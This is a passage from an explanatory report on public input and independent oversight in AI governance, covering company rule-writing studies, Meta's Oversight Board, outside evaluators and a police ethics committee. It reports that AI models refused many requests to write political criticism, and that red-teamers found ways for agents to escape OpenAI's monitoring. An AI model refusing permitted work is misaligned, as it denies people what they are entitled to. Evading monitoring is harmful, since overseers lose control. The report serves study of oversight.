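The same model's answers to opinion-poll questions were less similar to Americans' answers than those of the model trained on Anthropic's rules. The gap was 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the model trained on the public's rules more often declined to give political opinions. If so, the result isn't a failure to follow those rules, because people can hold strong political views and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics.

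The public's model was more forthcoming on factual questions. It explained at length why scientists are sure the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. When asked whether murder should be legal, the public's model tended to argue against legalizing it, while the other tended to refuse to discuss the question. The researchers picked these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how often ordinary users would notice any.

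None of the tests directly measured how well either model followed its constitution. The experiment did have a traceable effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. This was a small change compared with adopting the public's whole constitution.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

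OpenAI publishes a rulebook, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. OpenAI had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people by February 2025, when *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that early findings had led to some changes but that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

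OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, a larger report, followed in August 2025. Researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking and scored ready-made criteria for a good answer. They could also write their own criteria.

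Participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI gave the document to its GPT-5 Thinking model, which ranked the same answers. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

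This does not mean that 80% of people approve of the Model Spec. Many of its rules are vague, and another model might apply them differently. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of its agreement with people may come from that training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges both problems. A better test would also have the model rank the answers without the Spec and measure how far agreement fell.

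The researchers turned disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher caught things the automated method missed, such as how much participants would value recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent, but one person cannot read the explanations of a million participants.

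Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against OpenAI's safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the study could not measure, such as mass political manipulation. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

### Which preferences OpenAI adopted

Two outside summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe one change OpenAI adopted and two it did not. Later versions of the Model Spec are consistent with these accounts.

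| Subject | OpenAI's decision | Rule in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted clearer wording | Allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Rejected because of the risk of mass targeting | Still banned if it is designed to manipulate them |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed for more research and product work | Still banned outside contexts such as science, history, news and art |

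The adopted change made little difference to what the rule allowed. In April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec already permitted general persuasive content that supported or criticised a particular politician, party or campaign. By October, OpenAI had changed the rule to permit content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of its subject. The new wording defines the permitted audience more clearly, but a user could get a speech supporting a candidate under either version.

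The October version also has a new example in which the model writes a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy for gay and trans people is harmful. The example permits the model to criticise pseudoscientific practices, one of the areas where participants had disagreed with the Spec. The example may well have come from the study, but its timing and subject alone don't prove that.

OpenAI kept its restrictions on political targeting and erotica, although many participants supported relaxing them. LLMBase concludes that the company, not the people it surveyed, has the final say. OpenAI had warned that it was less likely to accept changes to rules near the top of its hierarchy, which override instructions from developers and users. Both restrictions were at the top level in April 2025, so participants disagreed with OpenAI most on some of the rules they had the least chance of changing.

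One reasonable argument for keeping these restrictions is that participants judged individual answers and did not have to consider what would happen if millions of people used the same feature. Someone can see nothing wrong with one persuasive letter to a neighbour and still oppose a system that writes a different letter to every voter. People who ranked answers to requests for erotica did not have to weigh children's safety or emotional dependence on chatbots. OpenAI could have explained these risks and asked again to find out whether participants still disagreed, but its reviewers answered on the public's behalf instead.

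Even if the public changes a rule, the model may not change much. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, found that models often fall short of their developers' written rules. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% and scored lower on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Newer models may do better.

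### Rules for one question at a time

Broad rules such as "be objective" can be interpreted in many ways. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) contains much more specific criteria, which participants in OpenAI's study scored and wrote. After cleaning, the dataset has around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, people wanted evidence from real trials, arguments on both sides and no hint that poor people are lazy.

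The criteria often conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted the model to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context or point out drawbacks for women. The full dataset keeps these conflicts. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

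Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). To score a model's answer with the full dataset, the researchers add up a value for every criterion that the answer meets, and then divide by the highest achievable total:

value of a criterion = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The second factor gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the weight grows slowly. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, its value is 5 × 2, or 10. A criterion that one person writes and rates at 10 has the same value. This matters because participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so only the author rated each one. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, a statement needed broad support from other people before it became a rule.

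To test the scores, the researchers showed new answers to 140 of the prompts to 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. So criteria from the public predict a group's average preferences fairly well, but are less reliable for any one person.

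Hitzig and colleagues present the dataset as a tool for measuring models and studying disagreement, and stress that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's. A developer could use the scores to find where a new model departs from what participants asked for, even if it doesn't train on them. Someone would still have to decide when to follow the participants' views, because a high score can conflict with other aims, such as safety or intellectual freedom.

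### Meta's forums

Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects gave their views without discussing them. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum where 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed generative AI.

The forum used a method called deliberative polling. Organisers survey participants, give them briefing material with arguments for and against various proposals, and have them discuss it in small groups, which also put questions to experts. The organisers then repeat the survey to see whether opinions have changed. Comparing participants with similar people who did not attend helps separate the effect of the discussion from changes that would have happened anyway.

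After the discussions, most participants accepted that a chatbot could use a person's past conversations to improve its answers, and that it could behave like a human, as long as users were told. These answers are more useful than a vote for "transparency" because they state a condition a company could meet or fail to meet.

The survey results are still too general to use as training rules. A developer would have to decide, for example, how often the model should remind users that they are talking to a machine, and what it should say if someone asks it to stop. The results also cannot show whether Meta changed a product because of the forum. Public bodies that run citizens' juries have the same difficulty showing that a recommendation made a difference.

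### Public input to the 2026 rule documents

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, replacing a list of separate principles with a long explanation of how Claude should behave and why. The company said it sought feedback from outside experts while writing the document. Experts may spot problems that the public would miss, but they are not a representative sample of the people who use or are affected by a model.

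The new format also makes the 2023 method harder to repeat. People can vote on a one-sentence rule in seconds, and a researcher can put the winning sentences straight into a constitution. A long document whose parts depend on the reasoning around them would need another approach, such as asking a citizens' jury to read a chapter and propose amendments.

OpenAI's record is easier to follow because the company publishes notes on each revision. The 12 September 2025 entry in its *Model Release Notes* credits collective alignment with "several other improvements" to the Model Spec but does not list them. OpenAI does not mention the process in its notes on the next three updates, in October and December 2025 and August 2026. Those updates covered topics such as mental health, teenage users and how models should handle false premises.

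OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, so it organised the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the new version, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This arrangement gives users a say over their own conversations but gives the public no part in setting the limits that apply to everyone.

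## What have company oversight boards changed?

Company oversight boards have overturned individual decisions and persuaded companies to change some of their rules, but there is far less evidence of how much this helped the people affected. Most of the evidence comes from Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads and has recently begun to address AI.

How much an oversight board can achieve depends largely on who appoints its members, who funds it, what information the members can see, whether their decisions bind the company, and whether they publish those decisions. Two early boards failed because the company kept too much control over these matters.

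### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council of outsiders to advise it on AI ethics, with four meetings planned that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before its first meeting. Google had chosen the members on its own, so it could not point to a fair procedure when people objected to one of them, and nothing prevented it from closing the council.

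Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more useful board. In 2019 the company followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on body cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for Taser drones in schools. Nine board members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project. An advisory board can embarrass a company that ignores it, but members who resign have no say over what the company does next.

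The table compares these two boards with Meta's and with two newer arrangements. One is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose directors of the company. The other is the use of outside evaluators, specialists who test AI from inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Body | Who appoints members | Who pays | What members can see | Do decisions bind? | Do they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
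| Google's council | Google | Google | Nothing, as it never met | No | No |
| Axon's board | Axon | Axon | Plans that Axon showed them | No | Yes |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees, from the Board's own candidates | Meta, through a trust | What Meta provides | On single posts, but not on policy | Yes, with reasons |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Terms not public as of July 2026 | Terms not public as of July 2026 | Yes, on the choice of directors | No |
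| Outside evaluators | Their own organisations, which the company selects | Varies | Internal systems, within agreed limits | No | Yes, after redactions |

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Facebook (now Meta) announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after criticism over hate speech in Myanmar, misuse of personal data and unexplained removals of legitimate posts. According to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's account of its first five years, people inside the company recognised that executives should not make such important decisions alone. The Board has about 20 members from different countries, professions and political backgrounds. They are experts rather than a representative sample of Meta's users, but anyone can comment on a case, and the Board has received more than 11,000 comments.

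Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has committed if it dislikes a decision. Members serve fixed terms. Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them select the other original members, but the Board now finds its own candidates. The trust had enough money to last until 2027, and Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta had extended this through 2028. Meta can still decline to renew the funding after that, which gives the Board some reason to stay on workable terms with the company.

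A case usually starts when a user whose appeal to Meta has failed turns to the Oversight Board, although Meta can also refer difficult questions. The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) describes a typical case. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a realistic fake video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The councillor and another person reported it. Meta's systems did not select the video for human review, and no employee looked at it even after both people appealed. The other person then appealed to the Board.

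When the Board raised the case, Meta decided the video broke no rules and did not need a label saying it was AI-generated. Most Board members thought the video broke Meta's rule against hateful conduct because it accused refugees as a whole of sexual crimes. A minority thought it targeted the councillor's supposed opinions, and that Meta should be slower to remove political speech. In September 2026, ten months after the video appeared, the Board ordered Meta to take it down.

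Meta has to obey an order like this. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but may reject the recommendations. On Arnstein's ladder, the Board has real power over individual posts but only an advisory role in setting the rules applied to billions of others.

### What Meta has agreed to

Meta had responded to 326 Oversight Board recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). The Board says Meta has implemented 75% of its recommendations, a figure that includes those carried out only in part (Mansour, *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*). If that share holds for all 326, Meta has fully or partly implemented about 245. The percentage counts small clarifications and major reforms equally.

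The Board's data team does its own tracking of each recommendation and asks Meta for proof of what it has done, but it still needs Meta's cooperation to find out what a change achieved.

A case decided in March 2026 shows more clearly what Meta's agreement can mean. The Board reviewed a fabricated video of an attack on Israel during the 2025 war with Iran and made seven recommendations about AI-generated content. Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, describes how Meta answered them in May.

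| Meta's answer | Number | What the Board had asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 1 | A separate set of rules for AI-generated content |
| Already part of its work | 1 | Acting on dangerous misinformation in a crisis without relying only on outside partners to flag it |
| Partly implemented | 3 | Measures such as better detection tools, stronger watermarks and information about where media came from |
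| Assessing feasibility | 2 | More consistent "High Risk" labels, and a clear explanation of penalties for not disclosing AI-made content |

Mansour objects that partial measures are not enough when deceptive content is spreading so fast that people have begun to doubt genuine reporting. Meta has been assessing the feasibility of a few earlier recommendations for more than two years. If an assessment never ends, the effect on users is the same as if Meta had refused, but Meta does not have to defend a refusal.

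Some of the changes Meta made were substantial. A whistleblower had revealed a programme called cross-check, which gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta could remove them. Posts that broke the rules could stay up for weeks or months while awaiting review. The Board investigated and made 32 recommendations. Meta then changed how it chose users for the programme and worked through the backlog. For 90% of the review tasks created in the first half of 2023, the time to resolve them was 96% shorter than in the previous six months.

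The Board also got Meta to adopt a protocol for crises such as wars and a framework for judging Meta's own work during elections. The Board had not yet been able to assess the election framework when it published its five-year account.

### Whether users were better off

Meta can adopt a recommendation without anyone benefiting from it. The five-year account includes several more direct measurements of the effect on users, though what they prove varies considerably.

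Two changes concern political and religious speech that Meta had been removing by mistake. During the 2022 protests in Iran, the Board argued that a slogan literally meaning "death to Khamenei" was political rhetoric, not a threat. After Meta allowed the slogan, Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. Meta also relaxed its treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", which had caused more removals than any other word. The daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word then rose by 19.5%.

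These increases would be expected if Meta stopped removing legitimate posts, but news events could also have led more people to use the words. The Iran comparison followed the same accounts, so a change in who was posting can't explain the increase there, but events still could. The "shaheed" figure also doesn't measure how many of the additional posts praised violence, which Meta's old rule was meant to prevent.

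Changes to how Meta treats individual users offer more direct evidence. People who commit a first, less serious violation can now complete a short lesson instead of receiving a strike, which can lead to account restrictions. In three months of 2025, nearly 3 million people started the lesson and more than 80% finished it, so roughly 2.4 million avoided a strike, which benefited them whether or not they broke fewer rules afterwards.

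Meta also began telling people which rule they had allegedly broken, and whether a government had asked it to remove their post. Turner reports that Meta now notifies users about close to 100% of the content it restricts under local law. Users need to know why a post was removed to be able to challenge the decision.

Other figures measure activity more than benefit. In February 2024 Meta received over 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed as hateful, and 80% of them used a new option to explain what they had meant. The number who got their posts back would be more informative. Over 28 days, a new classifier sent human reviewers about 1,000 breast cancer posts that Meta would previously have removed automatically. The benefit depends on how many of those posts the reviewers left up.

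The figures for AI labels are the hardest to interpret. Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook users saw more than 360 million items with the labels and clicked on the label for about 6 million of them, or under 2%. On Instagram, the share was about 4%. Some people will have read a label without clicking on it, and the click rates don't measure whether the labels kept anyone from being deceived.

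All these measurements come from Meta or the Board's data team. In a stronger test, Meta would introduce a new rule in some countries before others, and independent reviewers would check a sample of removed posts in each. Outsiders cannot do this without Meta's data, which the company does not always provide. After Meta wrongly removed posts from both sides of the US abortion debate, the Board asked it to publish the data it uses to judge the accuracy of its rule on violent speech. According to the Board's records, Meta has not done so.

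At the Board's request, Meta once commissioned an outside study of a suspected harm. Business for Social Responsibility, an advisory organisation, examined how Facebook had moderated posts about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in May 2021. The study concluded that Facebook's decisions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, partly because the company lacked staff with the right language skills. Meta promised to hire moderators who knew the relevant dialects. The study is good evidence of a problem, but it came too early to measure whether the remedy worked.

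### The Board's work on AI in 2026

The Board issued two deepfake rulings on 17 September 2026, one on the councillor's case and the other on a video of a young Muslim campaigner. Someone had altered a news interview about women's health so that the campaigner appeared to announce a government health post and give advice she never gave, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026). The Board ordered Meta to remove that video too. Constantin's *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (2026) reports that the Board made nine recommendations across the two cases and called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" for the rise of AI-generated content.

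The rulings did not fix those rules. Most members thought that if the councillor's video had not been hate speech, Meta should have given it a "High Risk AI" label rather than removing it as misinformation. One minority preferred a milder label, and another wanted removal because Meta rarely applies its labels. An equally false video of a politician might therefore have stayed online if it insulted no protected group. The Board asked Meta to use the "High Risk" label more widely and to impose tougher penalties. It had already raised these subjects in March, and Meta was still assessing what was feasible.

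In July the Board went beyond Meta's platforms and tested language models. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Researchers asked them to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that allow such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, mostly to computers in the United States, so local law could not explain the refusals. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the King of Thailand, citing Thai law on insulting the monarchy.

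The models refused to give opinions about restrictive governments no more often than about permissive ones. When they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because of the danger to the protester. That may be sensible advice for someone living there, but a user in Sydney who wants a flyer for a protest outside an embassy faces much less danger.

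The Board acknowledges that it used few prompts and cannot tell whether training data, deliberate restrictions or something else caused the difference. It wants developers to publish government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a legal restriction has influenced an answer. But developers don't have to reply, because the Board's formal powers cover only Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. In this study the Board acted as a research group, with no more access to the models than any paying customer.

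### Whether the model could work for AI developers

The Board wants a larger role. Carozza (2026), in *What We're Working on Next*, announced plans to work with more companies and to press for safeguards in the design of language models. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, describes the July study as part of an effort to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. On 1 October 2026 the Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

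Two of the Board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), had already proposed in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that AI companies create oversight bodies with irrevocable funding and with members from around the world whom the company can remove only for good cause. These bodies would judge the company against standards it cannot rewrite, such as international human rights law. They would publish their reasons, and the company would have to respond publicly to both their binding decisions and their advice.

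Yoshino and Lemos argue that laws are necessary but arrive too slowly, and that restraining a powerful private company is basically the same problem for AI as for social media. They have an interest in the model because they helped to run it, although they concede that it is "far from perfect". The strongest argument for the model is that the Board publishes its reasons and tracks Meta's replies, so outsiders can see exactly which advice Meta rejected in May 2026, which is more than they can learn about most companies' internal committees.

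Critics doubt that a board can supervise a system used by hundreds of millions of people by picking a few cases. Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* raised this doubt about the proposal, and also asked whether a board created by a company might simply give corporate power new legitimacy. The Board has issued a little over 200 decisions since 2021, while Meta's users post billions of items a day. A decision can set a precedent for other posts, but only if Meta applies it to them.

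Chatbots would make the problem of scale worse. Most conversations with them are private, so there may be no one besides the user to report a harmful answer. A board also can't take back advice that someone has already followed. To have much effect, it would need a say over training rules, product releases or pre-release tests, and no company has given the Oversight Board such powers. When Meta created the Board, people hoped that other platforms would join it or build their own, but by its fifth anniversary none had.

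### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, has outside trustees who select members of the board of directors. By July 2026, the directors they had chosen made up a majority of the board. Directors can dismiss a chief executive or refuse to approve a plan, so on paper the trustees have more power over AI development than the Oversight Board has over Meta's policies.

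But the power is indirect, because trustees choose board members, who may later disagree with them, and do not rule on whether Anthropic should release a particular model. Yoshino and Lemos call the Trust "genuinely innovative" but criticise its secrecy. When they wrote, its governing agreement was not public, trustees served only one-year terms, and shareholders kept poorly understood powers to override them. Without published decisions, outsiders cannot link a change at Anthropic to the trustees' actions.

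Just Security points out that the decisions of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of its board, are not public, and that OpenAI still added mental health features to its chatbot despite calls for caution. The committee may have approved the features or objected and been overruled. An analysis in Lawfare argues that independent committees have proved ineffective when they operate only at board level, and that companies also need safeguards within the teams doing the work.

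### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators may come closer to that work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, much the same access as its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation publishes its own findings on an agreed subject, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

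It is too early to say what these agreements have changed, but an earlier exercise at OpenAI suggests what such access can achieve. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that they found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that, when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such training for its most capable models. It may have planned this anyway, but the testers identified a specific gap in a system that no customer could have examined.

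The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, gives a standard for judging the agreements. It asks companies to:

- choose evaluators that they do not own and whose pay does not depend on the findings
- bring in several organisations with different expertise
- let evaluators publish, with redactions only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or privacy
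- protect them from lawsuits and loss of funding if the findings are unwelcome
- give them the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

Anthropic's agreement with METR provides good access, but Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. OpenAI has brought in more organisations but limits each to an agreed scope. How either company would react to a damaging report is still unknown, and that is when the protections against retaliation matter most.

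In both arrangements the company decides whom to let in. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this creates a conflict of interest and that developers should have to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers lose money if they misjudge the danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. It finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in more established industries.

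Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that their firing has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. All three worked on safety, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact during an investigation of a security incident. Accounts of the dismissals differ. If the three are right about the effect on their colleagues, an evaluator could have full access to the company's computers and still miss what its staff know.

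Companies choose these evaluators for their technical skill, and the evaluators do not represent the public. They can find out whether a monitoring system works, but testing can't settle how much risk people should have to accept or whose interests should come first. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared the evaluators' letter with three others on AI oversight. One of the three, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, came from 84 academics, civil society groups and technical experts, mostly based outside the rich Western countries. Its signatories wanted a broader process in which companies, civil society and technical experts develop assessment standards together. All four letters called for independent oversight, but relatively few people signed more than one.

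## What have public-sector committees and citizens' juries changed?

Public-sector committees have persuaded officials to change some AI tools and helped to stop at least one, but there is little evidence of how this affected the people the tools were used on. The best-documented committee advises West Midlands Police, which covers 2.9 million people in and around Birmingham, England. Citizens' juries show more clearly what informed members of the public want, but their conclusions are usually harder to connect to a change in a particular system.

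### How the West Midlands committee works

In 2018 West Midlands Police set up a Data Analytics Lab, whose staff build models that forecast, for instance, where knife crime will occur or which offenders will commit serious crimes. In 2019 the region's Police and Crime Commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, created an ethics committee to advise on the lab's work. The committee was the first of its kind in UK policing.

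The committee's chair, the law professor Marion Oswald, describes how it operates in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (2022), which she wrote in a personal capacity. She says the members are volunteers with expertise in areas such as data science, human rights and social exclusion, who sit alongside community representatives and senior people from the police and the commissioner's office. Between April 2019 and September 2020, the committee reviewed 18 projects, 13 of them from the lab.

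The committee meets about every three months. The lab sends a briefing paper, presents its project and answers questions. Members then discuss the project in private and choose from a fixed list of recommendations ranging from approval to rejection. The commissioner publishes most of the papers and minutes.

The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *01072020 EC Minutes and Advice* (2020) illustrates how the committee uses its options. Members voted on seven projects at that meeting and were unanimous each time.

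| Purpose of the project | Committee's advice |
|---|---|
| Predict where knife crime will occur | Provide more information |
| Predict where other violence will occur | Provide more information |
| Predict police demand from mental health incidents | Provide more information |
| Map "county lines" gangs, which exploit people to move drugs around the country | Approve with major amendments |
| Identify people involved in organised exploitation | Approve with major amendments |
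| Identify modern slavery | Approve with minor amendments |
| Predict who will commit serious violence | Reject |

Members kept asking what officers would do with a prediction. A forecast of knife crime might lead to youth workers being sent to a neighbourhood or to more searches of young Black men. Members also asked for papers that a lay member could understand. The lab had already dropped an eighth project itself after finding that reports of community tension did not help predict violence.

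The committee only advises, and the chief constable decides whether to use a tool. This puts it at placation on Arnstein's ladder, where outsiders have seats but officials keep the decision. Oswald notes that it cannot demand information, start its own investigations or insist that the police follow its advice. Kayser-Bril points out in *An English police force created its own ethics committee* that the police can also skip the committee if a system is "purely operational" or urgent, or if it concerns extremely serious crime.

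### The model that tried to predict serious violence

The project the committee rejected in July 2020 came from the National Data Analytics Solution, a programme that West Midlands Police led for several forces with Home Office funding. Its Most Serious Violence model was meant to identify people likely to commit violent offences.

The committee had been asking about the model for some time. In March 2020 the project team replied that it was reconsidering the problem and the data, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *26032020 EC Responses and Advice* (2020). By July the team had found inaccuracies in the earlier version and built a very different one. The new model would list the 100 people at highest risk, and officers would need a reason beyond the score before acting. Officers could also use the model to rank people they were already considering.

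Oswald gives the model's precision as 38% at best, meaning that at least 62 of every 100 people it flagged would not have done what it predicted. The team replied that the model should be compared with officers' own choices, and that early results for one group looked better than those choices. The comparison is fair if the police are going to pick people out anyway, because a poor model may still make fewer mistakes than an officer.

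But the committee had not seen enough evidence that the model would improve decisions. It also wanted safeguards to protect young people from unjust or coercive treatment, and complained that it had raised these concerns more than once without getting clear answers. One member felt the team was pushing ahead no matter what. The committee advised the police to discontinue the project.

The project did not go ahead. A later proposal, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022), says the team had paused the project because it included predictive analytics. The same document presents a separate tool that analyses violent crime without making predictions.

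The new tool still sorted individuals into categories. The "High Harm" group was the 10% of people linked to violence, as suspects or offenders, who had the highest scores for recent violent offences. Another category covered people whom the police had never suspected of violence but who had been a suspect or offender in some other crime and were directly connected to a recent violent suspect or offender. Removing the forecast therefore did not stop the police from using data to direct attention towards particular people. When the committee discussed the tool in November 2021, a member wanted examples of how it would help to tackle crime, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *2021 11 03 EC Minutes and Advice* (2022).

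The committee's contribution to stopping the first model is difficult to judge. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* that the committee's concerns about accuracy were part of the reason. Theirs is the main evaluation of the committee, and the committee's chair led it. A police interviewee told the researchers that the team had initially presented a figure of 54%, which members said was not good enough, and that a coding error meant the true figure was much lower. The interviewee said the team shelved the project partly as a result.

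The team had found inaccuracies before the July vote and might have abandoned the model even if the committee had approved it. But the committee clearly refused to accept weak performance, both before and after the team rebuilt the model, and put its reasons on the public record.

### Changes to other police tools

A second model is a more direct example of advice changing a system. It forecasts whether a known offender will commit a high-harm crime within two years. At its first meeting, in April 2019, the committee questioned the use of records from stop and search, the power to search people officers suspect of carrying something illegal. If officers search one group more often, the model may treat those searches as a sign of risk and send officers back to the same people. Kayser-Bril reports that the police then changed the model to count only searches that found something.

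Oswald and colleagues confirmed the change in the lab's briefing papers. A police interviewee said removing disputed data had not made the model less accurate. The change probably reduces the problem without solving it, because officers can find something only on the people they choose to search. Members also asked whether the remaining data could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The lab tested this and said it could not.

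The same model shows how hard it is for a committee to keep track of a system's performance. The lab measured the model between September 2021 and April 2022 and reported these results:

| Measure | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | Share of all predictions that were right |
| Sensitivity | 75% | Share of future serious offenders whom the model flagged |
| Specificity | 93% | Share of everyone else whom it correctly left alone |
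| Precision | 38% | Share of flagged people who became serious offenders |

All four figures are consistent with a group in which about 54 of every 1,000 offenders go on to commit a high-harm crime. The model would flag 41 of those 54 and miss 13. It would also wrongly flag 66 of the other 946. So the model can be right 92% of the time even though most of the people it flags do not go on to commit such a crime. This happens because serious offending is rare, so even a small error rate among the other offenders produces more false alarms than correct warnings.

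In November 2022 the committee received results showing that precision had fallen since the first tests, but Oswald and colleagues found no comment on the fall in the minutes of that meeting or later ones. A rebuilt version performed better at first. The lab then proposed adding data on people whom the police suspected but had not charged, partly to improve precision. Some members worried that this would undermine the presumption of innocence and greatly increase the number of people flagged as high risk. The proposal was still under discussion in June 2024. The lab's own review suggested that the officers who manage offenders did not use the forecast much, which limits both the good and the harm it could do.

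The committee has since become the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. The most concrete recent example of its influence is Andi-Esra, an AI chatbot that answers calls to 101, the UK police non-emergency number. According to the panel's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*, the police began telling callers that they were not talking to a real person after panel members raised the issue. Members also worried about callers who had trouble with the language or needed the emergency number, and the police redesigned the system so that callers could bypass the bot and reach a human.

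These changes should help callers, but the panel is describing its own achievements and gives no figures for how many people use the bypass or how often the chatbot misses an emergency. The panel also says the chatbot has helped make the force one of the best in the country at answering calls, which is evidence that the chatbot works but not that the panel's changes improved it.

Two other cases had less certain results. One involved software that searches video for particular objects. The panel wanted the police to use it only in serious cases, to prevent it from becoming a tool of mass surveillance, and says its concerns contributed to the policy for using it. The panel also reviewed an algorithm that estimates whether people involved in stalking cases, as perpetrators or victims, will later commit or suffer a high-harm crime. Members feared that it would produce many false positives and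 false negatives, and asked the lab to bring it back after more work.

### What the 2024 evaluation found

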